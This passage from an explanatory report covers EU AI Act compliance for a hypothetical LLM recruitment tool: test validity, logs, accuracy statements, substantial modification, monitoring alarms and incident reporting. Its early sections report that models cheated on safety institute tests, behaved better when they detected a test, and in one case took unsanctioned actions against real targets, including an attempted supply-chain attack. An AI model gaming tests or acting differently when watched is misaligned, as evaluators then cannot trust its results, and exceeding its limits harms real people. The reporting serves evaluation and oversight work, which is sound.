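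*最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), records that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

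*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning for settings where more is at stake. Research Anthropic published in August 2026 gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the maker of the recruitment tool can't convert Gray Swan's 4.1% into a number of applicants. It has to write its own scenarios, such as a form that requires a driving licence number and a CV without one, and count how often the tool invents a number.

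### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is valid if success on it shows the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found widespread weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored abilities. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, so many of the rankings could reflect chance.

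The answer key can also be wrong. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. All the agents were clearly more accurate on those tasks. Their confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if its solution is marked wrong. Cheating, by contrast, raises scores because tasks that the model never solved count as successes.

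A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a high-risk product will perform, even if its users resemble the test cases. A model may do well on a benchmark called "reasoning" and still be poor at judging whether five years as a ward nurse meet a requirement for management experience. The provider needs test cases from the product's own task, with answers that people have checked.

### Models that detect a test

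A test is also a poor guide to how a model behaves in use if the model behaves differently when it detects the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 11 November 2026) reports a small experiment with a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

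The researcher calls these results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task. But if a similar effect occurred in a provider's test, the system could fail in use almost five times as often as it did in the test, and a larger sample would not reveal the error.

In its own audits, Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Correcting the test results would require knowing the direction and size of the effect.

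Awareness of being tested does not always make a model's behaviour look better. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

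In one of these runs, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies.

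They therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is also sensible for high-risk products. A provider should not dismiss a harmful output because the model's reasoning labelled the applicant as fictional, since the model might mislabel a real applicant the same way.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

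It is unclear how much of this applies to a tool that only scores CVs, because the experiments mostly involve agents with more opportunity to cheat or attack. The provider can check by running the same applications with and without a sentence saying they are part of a test. If the failure rates differ, the ordinary test results are unreliable. If they are the same, the provider still can't rule out that the model recognised both versions as tests. Realistic data help, because inconsistencies in a test environment can reveal that it is a test, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out.

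### The same agent in two offices

Test results can fail to carry over to a new setting even if the model never detects that it is being tested. In Project Vend, Anthropic's vending machine experiment, for example, the later version of the agent improved in the company's own offices but did badly at the Wall Street Journal. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, that version had a better model, better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as its chief executive.

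They add that users could easily manipulate the agent's decisions. The Journal's staff may have tried harder or found different weaknesses. With one trial in each office and no control over the other differences, it's impossible to tell from this case which factor mattered most. But success in one workplace didn't guarantee success in another, even though the task was nearly the same.

Job applicants have a strong reason to exploit a recruitment tool. A tool that performs well on 1,497 honest CVs may fail once advice on how to raise its scores spreads online. The provider should therefore ask some testers to get the highest score they can for an unqualified applicant. It should report those results separately from the estimate of the ordinary failure rate, because nobody knows in advance what share of applicants will try the same tricks.

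### Which assumptions of pre-release testing hold up

Testing before release relies on past runs being a guide to future ones. This is reasonable for a failure rate if the model, settings and mix of cases stay the same and the test includes enough different cases. The evidence does not support it for a single decision, because models can reverse their answer to an identical question.

Irrelevant details are less likely to affect results in narrow tasks than in open-ended ones, but the medical and hiring studies are reason enough to test for this every time. Little evidence suggests that a more accurate model is also more consistent, or that a rate from a public benchmark applies to a particular product.

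The weakest assumption is that a system will behave as well in use as it did in testing. A realistic test can reveal ways the system fails, but good behaviour in the test may depend on cooperative users or on signs that the system is being tested. Running the system in the background on real job applications can reveal some of these differences before recruiters rely on its scores.

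## Technical documentation, logs and instructions for use

Test results are useful to other people only if they can check how the provider obtained them, and whether the system in use is still the one it tested. The AI Act therefore requires three kinds of records for different readers:

| Record | Main readers | Contents | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | National authorities and notified bodies | How the provider built and tested the system, and why it complies | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
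| Logs (Article 12) | Provider, deployer and authorities | Events while the system runs | Six months |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployers | What the system does, how well it does it and how to use it | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |

Articles 18 and 19 of the AI Act set how long providers must keep documentation and logs. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reproduces both articles in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP notes on its *Record-Keeping* page.

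If an applicant complains after eight months, the log of their application may therefore be gone, even though the technical documentation still exists. Six months is only the minimum, and the retention period must suit the system's purpose. Storage is unlikely to be a problem for the recruitment tool, because 100,000 records of 50 kilobytes each take up only 5 gigabytes. Data protection law is a greater constraint, since CVs contain personal data that a company may not keep longer than necessary. Removing names early would protect applicants' privacy, but it would also stop the provider from discovering that the tool marks down people with two surnames.

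### The technical file

The provider must complete the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. Three items are especially important for a system with variable outputs:

- "metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements";
- the system's "capabilities and limitations in performance", including its accuracy for specific groups;
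- the system's "foreseeable unintended outcomes", and anything about it that could endanger people's health, safety or rights or lead to discrimination.

Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate for the system. The maker of the recruitment tool would struggle to justify an accuracy figure based on a single run per application if it knew that scores vary between runs. It can list the hazards from its risk assessment, such as "a qualified applicant is rejected", under unintended outcomes.

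The technical documentation must include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider should keep the result of every run as well as the averages. An inspector who sees only that 1,500 runs produced no failures can't tell whether those runs tested 1,500 applications once each or 300 applications five times each.

Other items are difficult for a company that doesn't run its own model. Annex IV requires a description of the hardware the system is intended to run on, the versions of relevant software, and how the provider used or modified pre-trained systems from other companies. The maker of the recruitment tool can describe its own software in detail. For the hosted model, it may know little more than the supplier, the model's name and version, and the dates it used the model.

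Technical files will probably be longer in the early years, because providers that have no cited standards to follow must describe their own solutions in detail. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create and notified bodies must accept, but they still have to do the tests that the form describes. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a separate chapter on undesired results and sources of risk.

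### What the logs must record

Article 12 requires logs, throughout the system's lifetime, of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after release, or to deployers' monitoring of its operation.

The guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. Article 12(3) sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification. The list includes the time of each use, the reference database and the people who verified a match. BAUER GROUP's page wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general.

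CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. For the recruitment tool, this would cover an application that the software should have referred to a recruiter but didn't. The draft also requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log.

Many of the draft's examples come from industrial equipment, such as temperature readings and devices switching on or off. The draft also mentions changes in the accuracy of predictions. These are much harder to log than a temperature, because the recruitment tool can't detect a drop in its own accuracy unless someone supplies correct answers for comparison.

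The draft could also lengthen the six-month period. If a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until the harm and its cause can be identified. A lost job opportunity may well be irreversible, so the maker of the recruitment tool should consider how long applicants usually take to complain.

### What it would take to replay a decision

Traditional record-keeping relies on the assumption that an inspector can reconstruct what happened from the record. If a lift stops between floors, an engineer can load the same control software, feed it the recorded sensor signals and expect the same fault.

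Suppose an inspector wants to do the same with the application that the recruitment tool scored at 64. An exact replay would require everything in this table:

| Requirement | Can a provider using a hosted model obtain it? |
|---|---|
| Model version | It can record the version's name, but it can't keep a copy of a closed model |
| Full input, including the provider's instructions and the CV text as the model received it | Yes, except for any text the supplier adds |
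| Retrieved documents | Yes, if it saves copies and not just links |
| Settings, such as the temperature | Yes for those it controls, but not for the supplier's internal settings |
| Random seed | Only if the supplier lets customers set it or reports it |
| Results from other software tools | Yes, if it saves them |
| Numerical environment, including the hardware and the other requests in the batch | No |

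The numerical environment matters because rounding can differ with server load. The maker of the tool therefore can't guarantee an exact replay, however careful its own records are. If the supplier withdraws the old model, even an approximate replay becomes impossible. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can save everything listed in the table. With a tested deterministic mode, it wouldn't need to save the exact batch.

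### Replaying a decision and auditing it

Replaying a decision means running the system again and getting the same output, while auditing it means using the record to establish what the system did and whether that was right.

An inspector can often audit a decision without replaying it. If the log shows that the software passed only the first page of a two-page CV to the model, the inspector has found the fault. If the model received the whole CV and reported that the applicant had no driving licence, although page two lists one, the inspector can see the mistake without knowing what caused it. A log that contains only the score of 64 would show neither problem.

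The law appears to require records good enough for an audit. Article 12 calls for "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose and doesn't mention reproducing an output. CEN-CENELEC's draft describes traceability as being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the logs. The provider or an authority must be able to use that account to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

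This definition is achievable for a hosted model, but it has two weaknesses. The provider can verify the version only if the supplier reports changes reliably. A log could also meet the definition by recording that the right version processed the CV, without any information about why the score was 64. To protect applicants, the provider should also save the evidence the tool used, such as the lines it quoted from the CV.

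An exact replay also wouldn't show the inspector whether 64 was a typical score for that CV. A second score of 64 would only confirm the record. Running the saved application 20 times under normal conditions would be more useful. If only two scores fell below the employer's cut-off of 65, the applicant was probably unlucky. If 19 did, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the inspector should look for a consistent error or a good reason for the low score.

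These repeated runs need the full input and the same model version, but not the original seed or batch. The provider should do them as soon as a complaint arrives, while that version is still available.

For an AI agent, the log also has to show the actions that led to the result. Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's foundational compliance task to be an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They describe recruitment agents that rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. If such an agent took an applicant's details from the wrong database entry, a log of the final ranking would not show the error. The log has to record each request the agent makes to another system and the data it gets back.

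### The logging standards

CEN-CENELEC submitted prEN 18229-1 to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did with the quality management standard, providers of Annex III systems will have about three months before their duties apply.

The draft also requires compliance with parts of the risk management draft, prEN 18228, and parts of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging. In May 2026, the draft cited ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. Companies can already design their logs around these texts, but the requirements may change.

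### What suppliers must hand over

Suppliers hold some of the information missing from the provider's records. The European Union's 2026 amendments to Article 25 address this differently depending on whether a company builds a high-risk system from supplied components or turns an existing AI system into one.

The maker of the recruitment tool uses a supplied model, so it needs the written agreement under Article 25(4). The agreement must specify information, capabilities, technical access and other help, but the Act leaves the details to the two companies. For a system with variable outputs, the agreement should cover at least:

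- a version identifier in every response, and notice before the model changes;
- how long old versions stay available;
- which settings customers can control, and whether a seed has any effect;
- known failure modes and any measurements of run-to-run variation;
- how long the supplier keeps its server logs.

The last item fills a gap in Article 19, which obliges the toolmaker to keep only the logs under its own control.

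Article 25(2) applies, for example, when an employer turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking applicants. The assistant's original provider must then give the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing.

The original provider owes none of this if it clearly ruled out high-risk use. The employer would still have to produce a complete technical file, but would have no right to the information it needs, so in practice it should choose another product. The exception protects a company from having to support uses it never wanted, but it does not protect applicants if an employer ignores the restriction.

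This exception applies only to Article 25(2). A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system can't use the exception to avoid the written agreement under Article 25(4), although it can refuse to supply the model for high-risk systems. Article 25(4) has its own exception for free and open-source tools and components, but this doesn't cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how a company that simply downloads a model would reach a written agreement with its developer.

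Under Article 53(1)(b), providers of general-purpose models must give companies that want to build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limitations well. This duty applies even without a contract. The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats and information about its training data, but not failure rates or run-to-run variation. Most free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

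Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough when several companies share responsibility for an AI agent. Even for the simpler recruitment tool, the supplier knows the model's general weaknesses, the toolmaker knows how it scores CVs and each employer knows its own cut-off. A supplier can't disclose a fault that appears only in nurses' CVs if it has never tested the model on them. Better documentation would help the toolmaker decide what to test, but the tests would still be needed.

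### An accuracy statement for employers

Employers depend on the instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the level of accuracy, including its metrics, that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups. Article 15(3) also requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics.

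For the recruitment tool, a statement with invented figures could read:

> The tool scored 12 of 9,720 qualified applicants below the cut-off of 65 (0.12%). At 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than 0.20%. It gave 124 of 2,000 unqualified applicants 65 or more (6.2%, upper bound 7.2%). The provider ran each application once, and two recruiters judged who was qualified without seeing the scores. The provider then ran 500 of the qualified applications ten times each. Four of them (0.8%) scored below 65 on some runs but not on others. Two scores for the same application differed by 7 points or more about a third of the time, so recruiters should not rely on such differences to rank applicants. None of the 97 qualified applicants with two surnames scored below 65, but the true rate for this group could be as high as 3%. These figures apply only to a cut-off of 65 and the model version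 of 3 May 2027 with default settings, and to text-based CVs in English or German for office and nursing jobs. The provider tested at different times of day in June 2027. It did not test scanned CVs, other languages or CVs with hidden instructions to the model.

A brochure could describe the same tool as "95% accurate". If one applicant in five is qualified, the tool makes the right decision for about 95% of applicants. A tool that rejected a quarter of qualified applicants and accepted no unqualified ones would also be 95% accurate. With 100,000 applications a year, the tool in the statement would wrongly reject about 25 people, and the other tool would wrongly reject 5,000.

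An employer also couldn't tell from the bare figure how large the test was. If the tool got 95 of 100 applications right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Nor could the employer tell whether the tool gives the same result twice or whether anyone tested it on nurses' CVs. A figure without a stated metric or conditions would probably not satisfy Article 13.

The longer statement takes a minute or two to read. That seems reasonable for a document meant to help deployers understand how the system works and evaluate it, as described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*. The provider can leave the detailed test results in the technical file.

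### Explaining a decision that could have gone the other way

An applicant may have a right to an explanation from the employer, even though they see neither the instructions nor the technical file. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, this right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

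Suppose the tool gives an applicant 64 points and the employer rejects her because the cut-off is 65. The provider then runs the same application another 20 times, and 13 of the scores are 65 or higher. It would be misleading to tell her only that her experience was insufficient, since the tool usually scored the same experience high enough to pass. An honest explanation would include her score, the cut-off, what the recruiter did, and the fact that most repeat runs met the cut-off.

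Article 86 doesn't expressly require the employer to mention the other runs. But if chance determined which side of the cut-off she fell on, it is hard to see how the employer could describe the tool's role properly without saying so.

Case law on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, supports a demanding standard. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, discusses a woman whom an algorithm judged too financially unreliable for a phone contract. In her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles that produced her actual result, and that general information about the algorithm was not enough.

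BEUC, a campaigning organisation, argues that the same standard should apply under Article 86 and that an explanation should help people recognise a breach of the law and decide whether to complain. The court has not yet extended the ruling to the AI Act. Still, the applicant can hardly decide whether to complain if she doesn't know that the tool usually scores her above the cut-off.

To find out why the model gave 64 points, the provider can change one fact in the CV and compare the results. Asking the model would not solve the problem, because it would write a new text, which might give plausible reasons that had no effect on the score. Suppose that adding a licence to the CV raises the average score by 7 points, and that scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. With one run of each version, there is a 16% chance that the CV with the licence gets the lower score. If the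 provider averages ten runs of each, the chance is below 0.1%. The employer can then tell the applicant with some confidence that the missing licence lowered her score.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If the employer's software automatically rejects everyone below 65, the GDPR will probably apply instead. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. When a recruiter makes the final decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply, so Article 86 could still help applicants.

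An applicant whom the tool rejects before 2 December 2027 may also be unable to rely on the right. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, the right applies from 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone it directly. But it depends on the system being classified as high-risk, and the amendments postponed the rules for that classification.

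## Changes after release, monitoring and incidents

The accuracy figures in the recruitment tool's instructions apply only to the model version of 3 May 2027. When the supplier replaces that version, the provider has to find out whether the figures are still correct and whether the tool now legally counts as a new product.

It does so after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after market entry counts as one if it meets two conditions:

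- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current users will keep using it. The maker of the recruitment tool would have to repeat its own assessment, though perhaps not all of it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, cites the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law. Under the guide, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This helps less when the modification is a new language model, because the new model can change any output, and the provider has to run the tests to learn which aspects are unaffected.

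The word "affects" in the definition is difficult because, read literally, it includes improvements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page goes further, since the recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. The Blue Guide's narrower test is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. This test is more sensible because the broader ones give providers a reason to leave known faults unfixed. Providers must still look beyond the average, because an update that cuts wrongful rejections from 200 to 150 a year but doubles them among people with foreign degrees has increased a risk.

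The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, but they had not been published when Schnurr's paper appeared in June 2026, and they still seemed to be unpublished in early December. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and don't count, similar to those in the EU's guidance on medical device software. Another model is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Its test is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

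### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and included them in the technical documentation (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). The United States has a comparable arrangement for medical devices, but the regulator approves the plan for changes, whereas under the AI Act the maker of a recruitment tool approves its own plan.

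The recruitment tool doesn't learn by itself, because the supplier's engineers decide when the model changes. The tool's maker may not need the exception, though, since the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. Whether a model update qualifies depends on how specific the plan has to be, since a statement such as "The supplier may replace the model at any time" applies to every update without setting any limits.

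Schnurr notes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define the initial assessment. A blanket sentence should not be enough, because the recital on learning systems requires the provider to have assessed the changes as well as determined them in advance. Nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. But a provider can assess a procedure for accepting one:

1. The tool stays on the old version until the new one has passed.
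2. The provider tests the new version on fresh applications, using the original metrics and thresholds.
3. It checks the results for each group and the variation between runs.
4. If any result falls outside the limits in the plan, the provider treats the update as a substantial modification.

It is uncertain whether an authority would accept such a plan. The case for it is good when the supplier corrects minor faults in the same model, but weak when a new generation of models has abilities that the risk assessment did not cover.

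### Common changes to the recruitment tool

Suppose the supplier replaces the hosted model without any plan in place, and the tool then exceeds its limit for wrongful rejections. This is clearly a substantial modification, because the definition does not depend on who made the change. It is less clear who is responsible. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make the supplier responsible for a recruitment tool it does not know about, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended. The written agreement between the two companies is a better place to settle what each must do when the model changes.

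The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect, because language models can react to trivial changes in wording. A corrected comma might change more scores than a new paragraph, so the provider has to measure the effect. Measurement is unnecessary when the edit changes the tool's intended purpose, for example by telling it to assess existing staff for promotion. Schnurr considers a move from one use listed in Annex III to another to be substantial, but finds the law ambiguous when a provider widens a single use, for instance from entry-level jobs to all jobs.

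Employers can cause similar problems by changing the settings. The tool's accuracy statement covers only a cut-off of 65, so an employer that raises the cut-off to 75 is using the tool in a way nobody has tested. The provider should test a range of cut-offs and make the software reject values outside that range.

The law is often easiest to apply when a provider gives an agent a new tool. If a recruitment agent that only ranked applicants can now send rejection emails, it can do harm that the original risk assessment did not cover, and a provider that had not planned this change would need a new assessment. Read-only access to a calendar might change very little. The law is much less clear about agents that find and use new tools on their own, because nobody at the company makes an identifiable change. A fixed list of permitted tools avoids this problem because each addition is then a decision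 the provider can assess.

The hardest case is an agent with memory, which might keep notes on recruiters' corrections and consult them when it ranks the next applicants. The model stays the same, but after six months the agent might mark down graduates of one college because recruiters rejected two of them in spring. This arguably counts as continued learning, which Recital 128 describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The exception in Article 43(4) would then apply if the provider had set limits in advance. Nannini and colleagues treat the boundary between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main compliance problems for agents, and in early 2026 found no AI Office guidance on it.

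Variation between units hardly matters for a hosted tool that every employer uses in the same form, but it matters again when the agent has memory. After a year, 200 employers could have 200 agents with different memories, and testing one would provide little evidence about the others. The provider could limit what the agent stores, clear the memory regularly, and run the same test applications through a sample of employers' agents each month.

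Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the grace period for older systems ends once their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to put off improvements. But a provider that rents its model may have to switch models anyway when the supplier withdraws the old version.

### Watching the system in use

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies (SpringLex, *Article 72*, 2024).

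The provider describes its methods in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template for the plan by 2 February 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page still shows. The European Union's amendments replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. If the Commission meets that deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use them.

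Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records that the monitoring and incident reporting duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 for AI in products such as medical devices. These duties probably have little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until later.

Deployers hold much of the necessary information. Article 26, as reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires them to monitor the system according to the instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. But a single employer sees too few cases to notice many problems. With 3,000 applications a year and a wrongful rejection rate of 0.2%, it can expect six wrongful rejections a year and will rarely recognise any of them. The provider therefore has to combine data from all its customers, and should secure the right to do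 so in its contracts with them.

### When to sound the alarm

Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 0.2% of applications. Each month, experienced recruiters review 2,000 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the scores, and they find four wrongful rejections on average. The number varies by chance, so the provider needs a rule for when to investigate. If it investigated whenever recruiters found five or more, it would do so in 37% of months even if the tool's error rate had not changed.

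If failures are independent, the monthly number *X* approximately follows a Poisson distribution, where *λ* is the expected number of failures. The probability of finding ten or more is:

$$P(X \ge 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

If reviewers expect four failures a month, the chance of seeing ten or more is about 0.8%, so an alarm set at ten sounds falsely about once in ten years. If the failure rate doubles, reviewers can expect eight failures a month, but the alarm sounds in only about 28% of months, so detecting the change takes three to four months on average.

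The provider can choose a lower number and accept more false alarms. The last column of this table assumes 100,000 applications a year, so that a doubled rate adds about 17 wrongful rejections a month:

| Alarm at | One false alarm every | Chance of an alarm each month after the rate doubles | Average time to detection | Additional wrongful rejections by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 months | 69% | 1.5 months | 24 |
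| 8 | 20 months | 55% | 1.8 months | 30 |
| 9 | 4 years | 41% | 2.5 months | 41 |
| 10 | 10 years | 28% | 3.5 months | 59 |
| 12 | 91 years | 11% | 8.9 months | 149 |

An alarm limit of eight looks better than one of ten for this tool. It leads to an unnecessary investigation about every 20 months and spares about 29 people a wrongful rejection each time the rate doubles. A much lower limit could backfire, because staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. The provider pays for the investigations while delay harms applicants, so the monitoring plan should fix the limit before the first results come in.

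Reviewing more decisions makes detection much more reliable but is expensive. At five minutes each, 2,000 reviews take 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. With 8,000 reviews, the provider would need four reviewers, but it could set the alarm at 27, keep false alarms at about 0.8% of months and detect a doubled rate in the first month about 83% of the time.

An easier improvement is to add up three months of results. An alarm set at 20 failures a quarter sounds falsely in about 2% of quarters, roughly the same as the monthly alarm set at ten. If the failure rate has doubled for the whole quarter, the quarterly alarm has an 82% chance of sounding, compared with 63% for the monthly alarm. The provider can keep the monthly alarm as well, to catch sudden jumps.

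These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every failure. If the true rate doubles but they miss half the failures, they will find only four a month, and an alarm set at ten will almost never sound. The total also does not show who is affected. If the tool stops misreading scanned certificates and starts misreading foreign ones, the reviewers may still find four failures a month.

Monitoring is a slow way to detect a bad model update. A provider that tests the new version before switching to it can find the problem before it affects any applicants. Monthly reviews are more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a change in how applicants write their CVs.

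### From an alarm to corrective action

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system is non-compliant must immediately bring it into compliance, or withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

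How a provider should respond to one alarm depends on what else has happened. If there was only a 1% chance beforehand that the failure rate had doubled that month, an alarm at ten raises it to only about 26%, and a quick second sample would be reasonable. If the supplier has just changed the model and the provider put the chance at 20% beforehand, the same alarm raises it to about 90%. The provider should then return to the old model while it investigates, if the supplier still offers it.

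A provider can disable hosted software in minutes, whereas recalling a lift component can take months. But Article 20 concerns the system and does not expressly require the provider to reopen decisions already made. If monitoring detects the fault after three and a half months, about 59 more people will have lost their chance of an interview. The provider should tell employers which applications the faulty version scored, so that recruiters can review them while the jobs are still open.

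If the employer has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may present such a risk, Article 26 requires it to inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and to suspend use.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report such an incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. Providers under the AI Office's exclusive competence report to that office instead.

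The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. There are also final deadlines, which The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* summarises and which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

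| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A hosted recruitment tool that discriminates could well cause one, because every customer gets the same fault at the same time. Its maker might then have two days to report it.

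Two days is too short to explain a language model's behaviour, and the Act does not require a full explanation by then. The provider may file an incomplete report and complete it later, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority.

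### Malfunctions within a stated failure rate

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and its instructions list an error rate of one call in 1,000. The system ranks a heart attack as non-urgent, the ambulance comes late and the caller dies. The company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the system's error rate matches the one in the instructions.

The company should have to report a death caused by a wrong ranking even if the error falls within its stated rate. The Act does not define "malfunctioning", so the company could argue that an expected error is not one. But Article 73 applies to an "incident or malfunctioning", and such a death is an incident in any ordinary sense. The definition also depends on the consequences and does not exempt expected errors. If it did, the company would not have to report any death until enough wrong rankings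 had occurred to disprove its stated rate, and an authority could not compare that rate with what happens in use.

A single wrong ranking is compatible with the stated rate of one in 1,000, so it does not show that the system breaches its accuracy requirement. If the monthly reviews suggest a rate of three in 1,000, the company has a compliance problem under Article 20, even if nobody has died.

Most of the recruitment tool's errors within the stated rate probably don't need to be reported. If a candidate loses an interview because the tool overlooked a certificate, that is unfair, but it doesn't necessarily breach an obligation that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination would be such a breach. Finding that the tool marks down people with two surnames, who may disproportionately belong to certain ethnic groups, could therefore be reportable even though the overall failure rate did not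 change.

### Proving the cause of a failure that does not recur

After the caller's death, the company runs the same call through the system 20 more times, and the system ranks it as urgent every time. This proves very little, because a system that gets this call wrong in one run out of 500 would still have a 96% chance of getting all 20 repeat runs right.

If the log contains the call and the rank that the dispatcher saw, the company can show that the system made the mistake without reproducing it. The company needs witnesses and medical evidence to establish whether the dispatcher relied on the rank and whether an earlier ambulance might have saved the caller. The repeat runs show whether the mistake was rare or would affect most similar calls.

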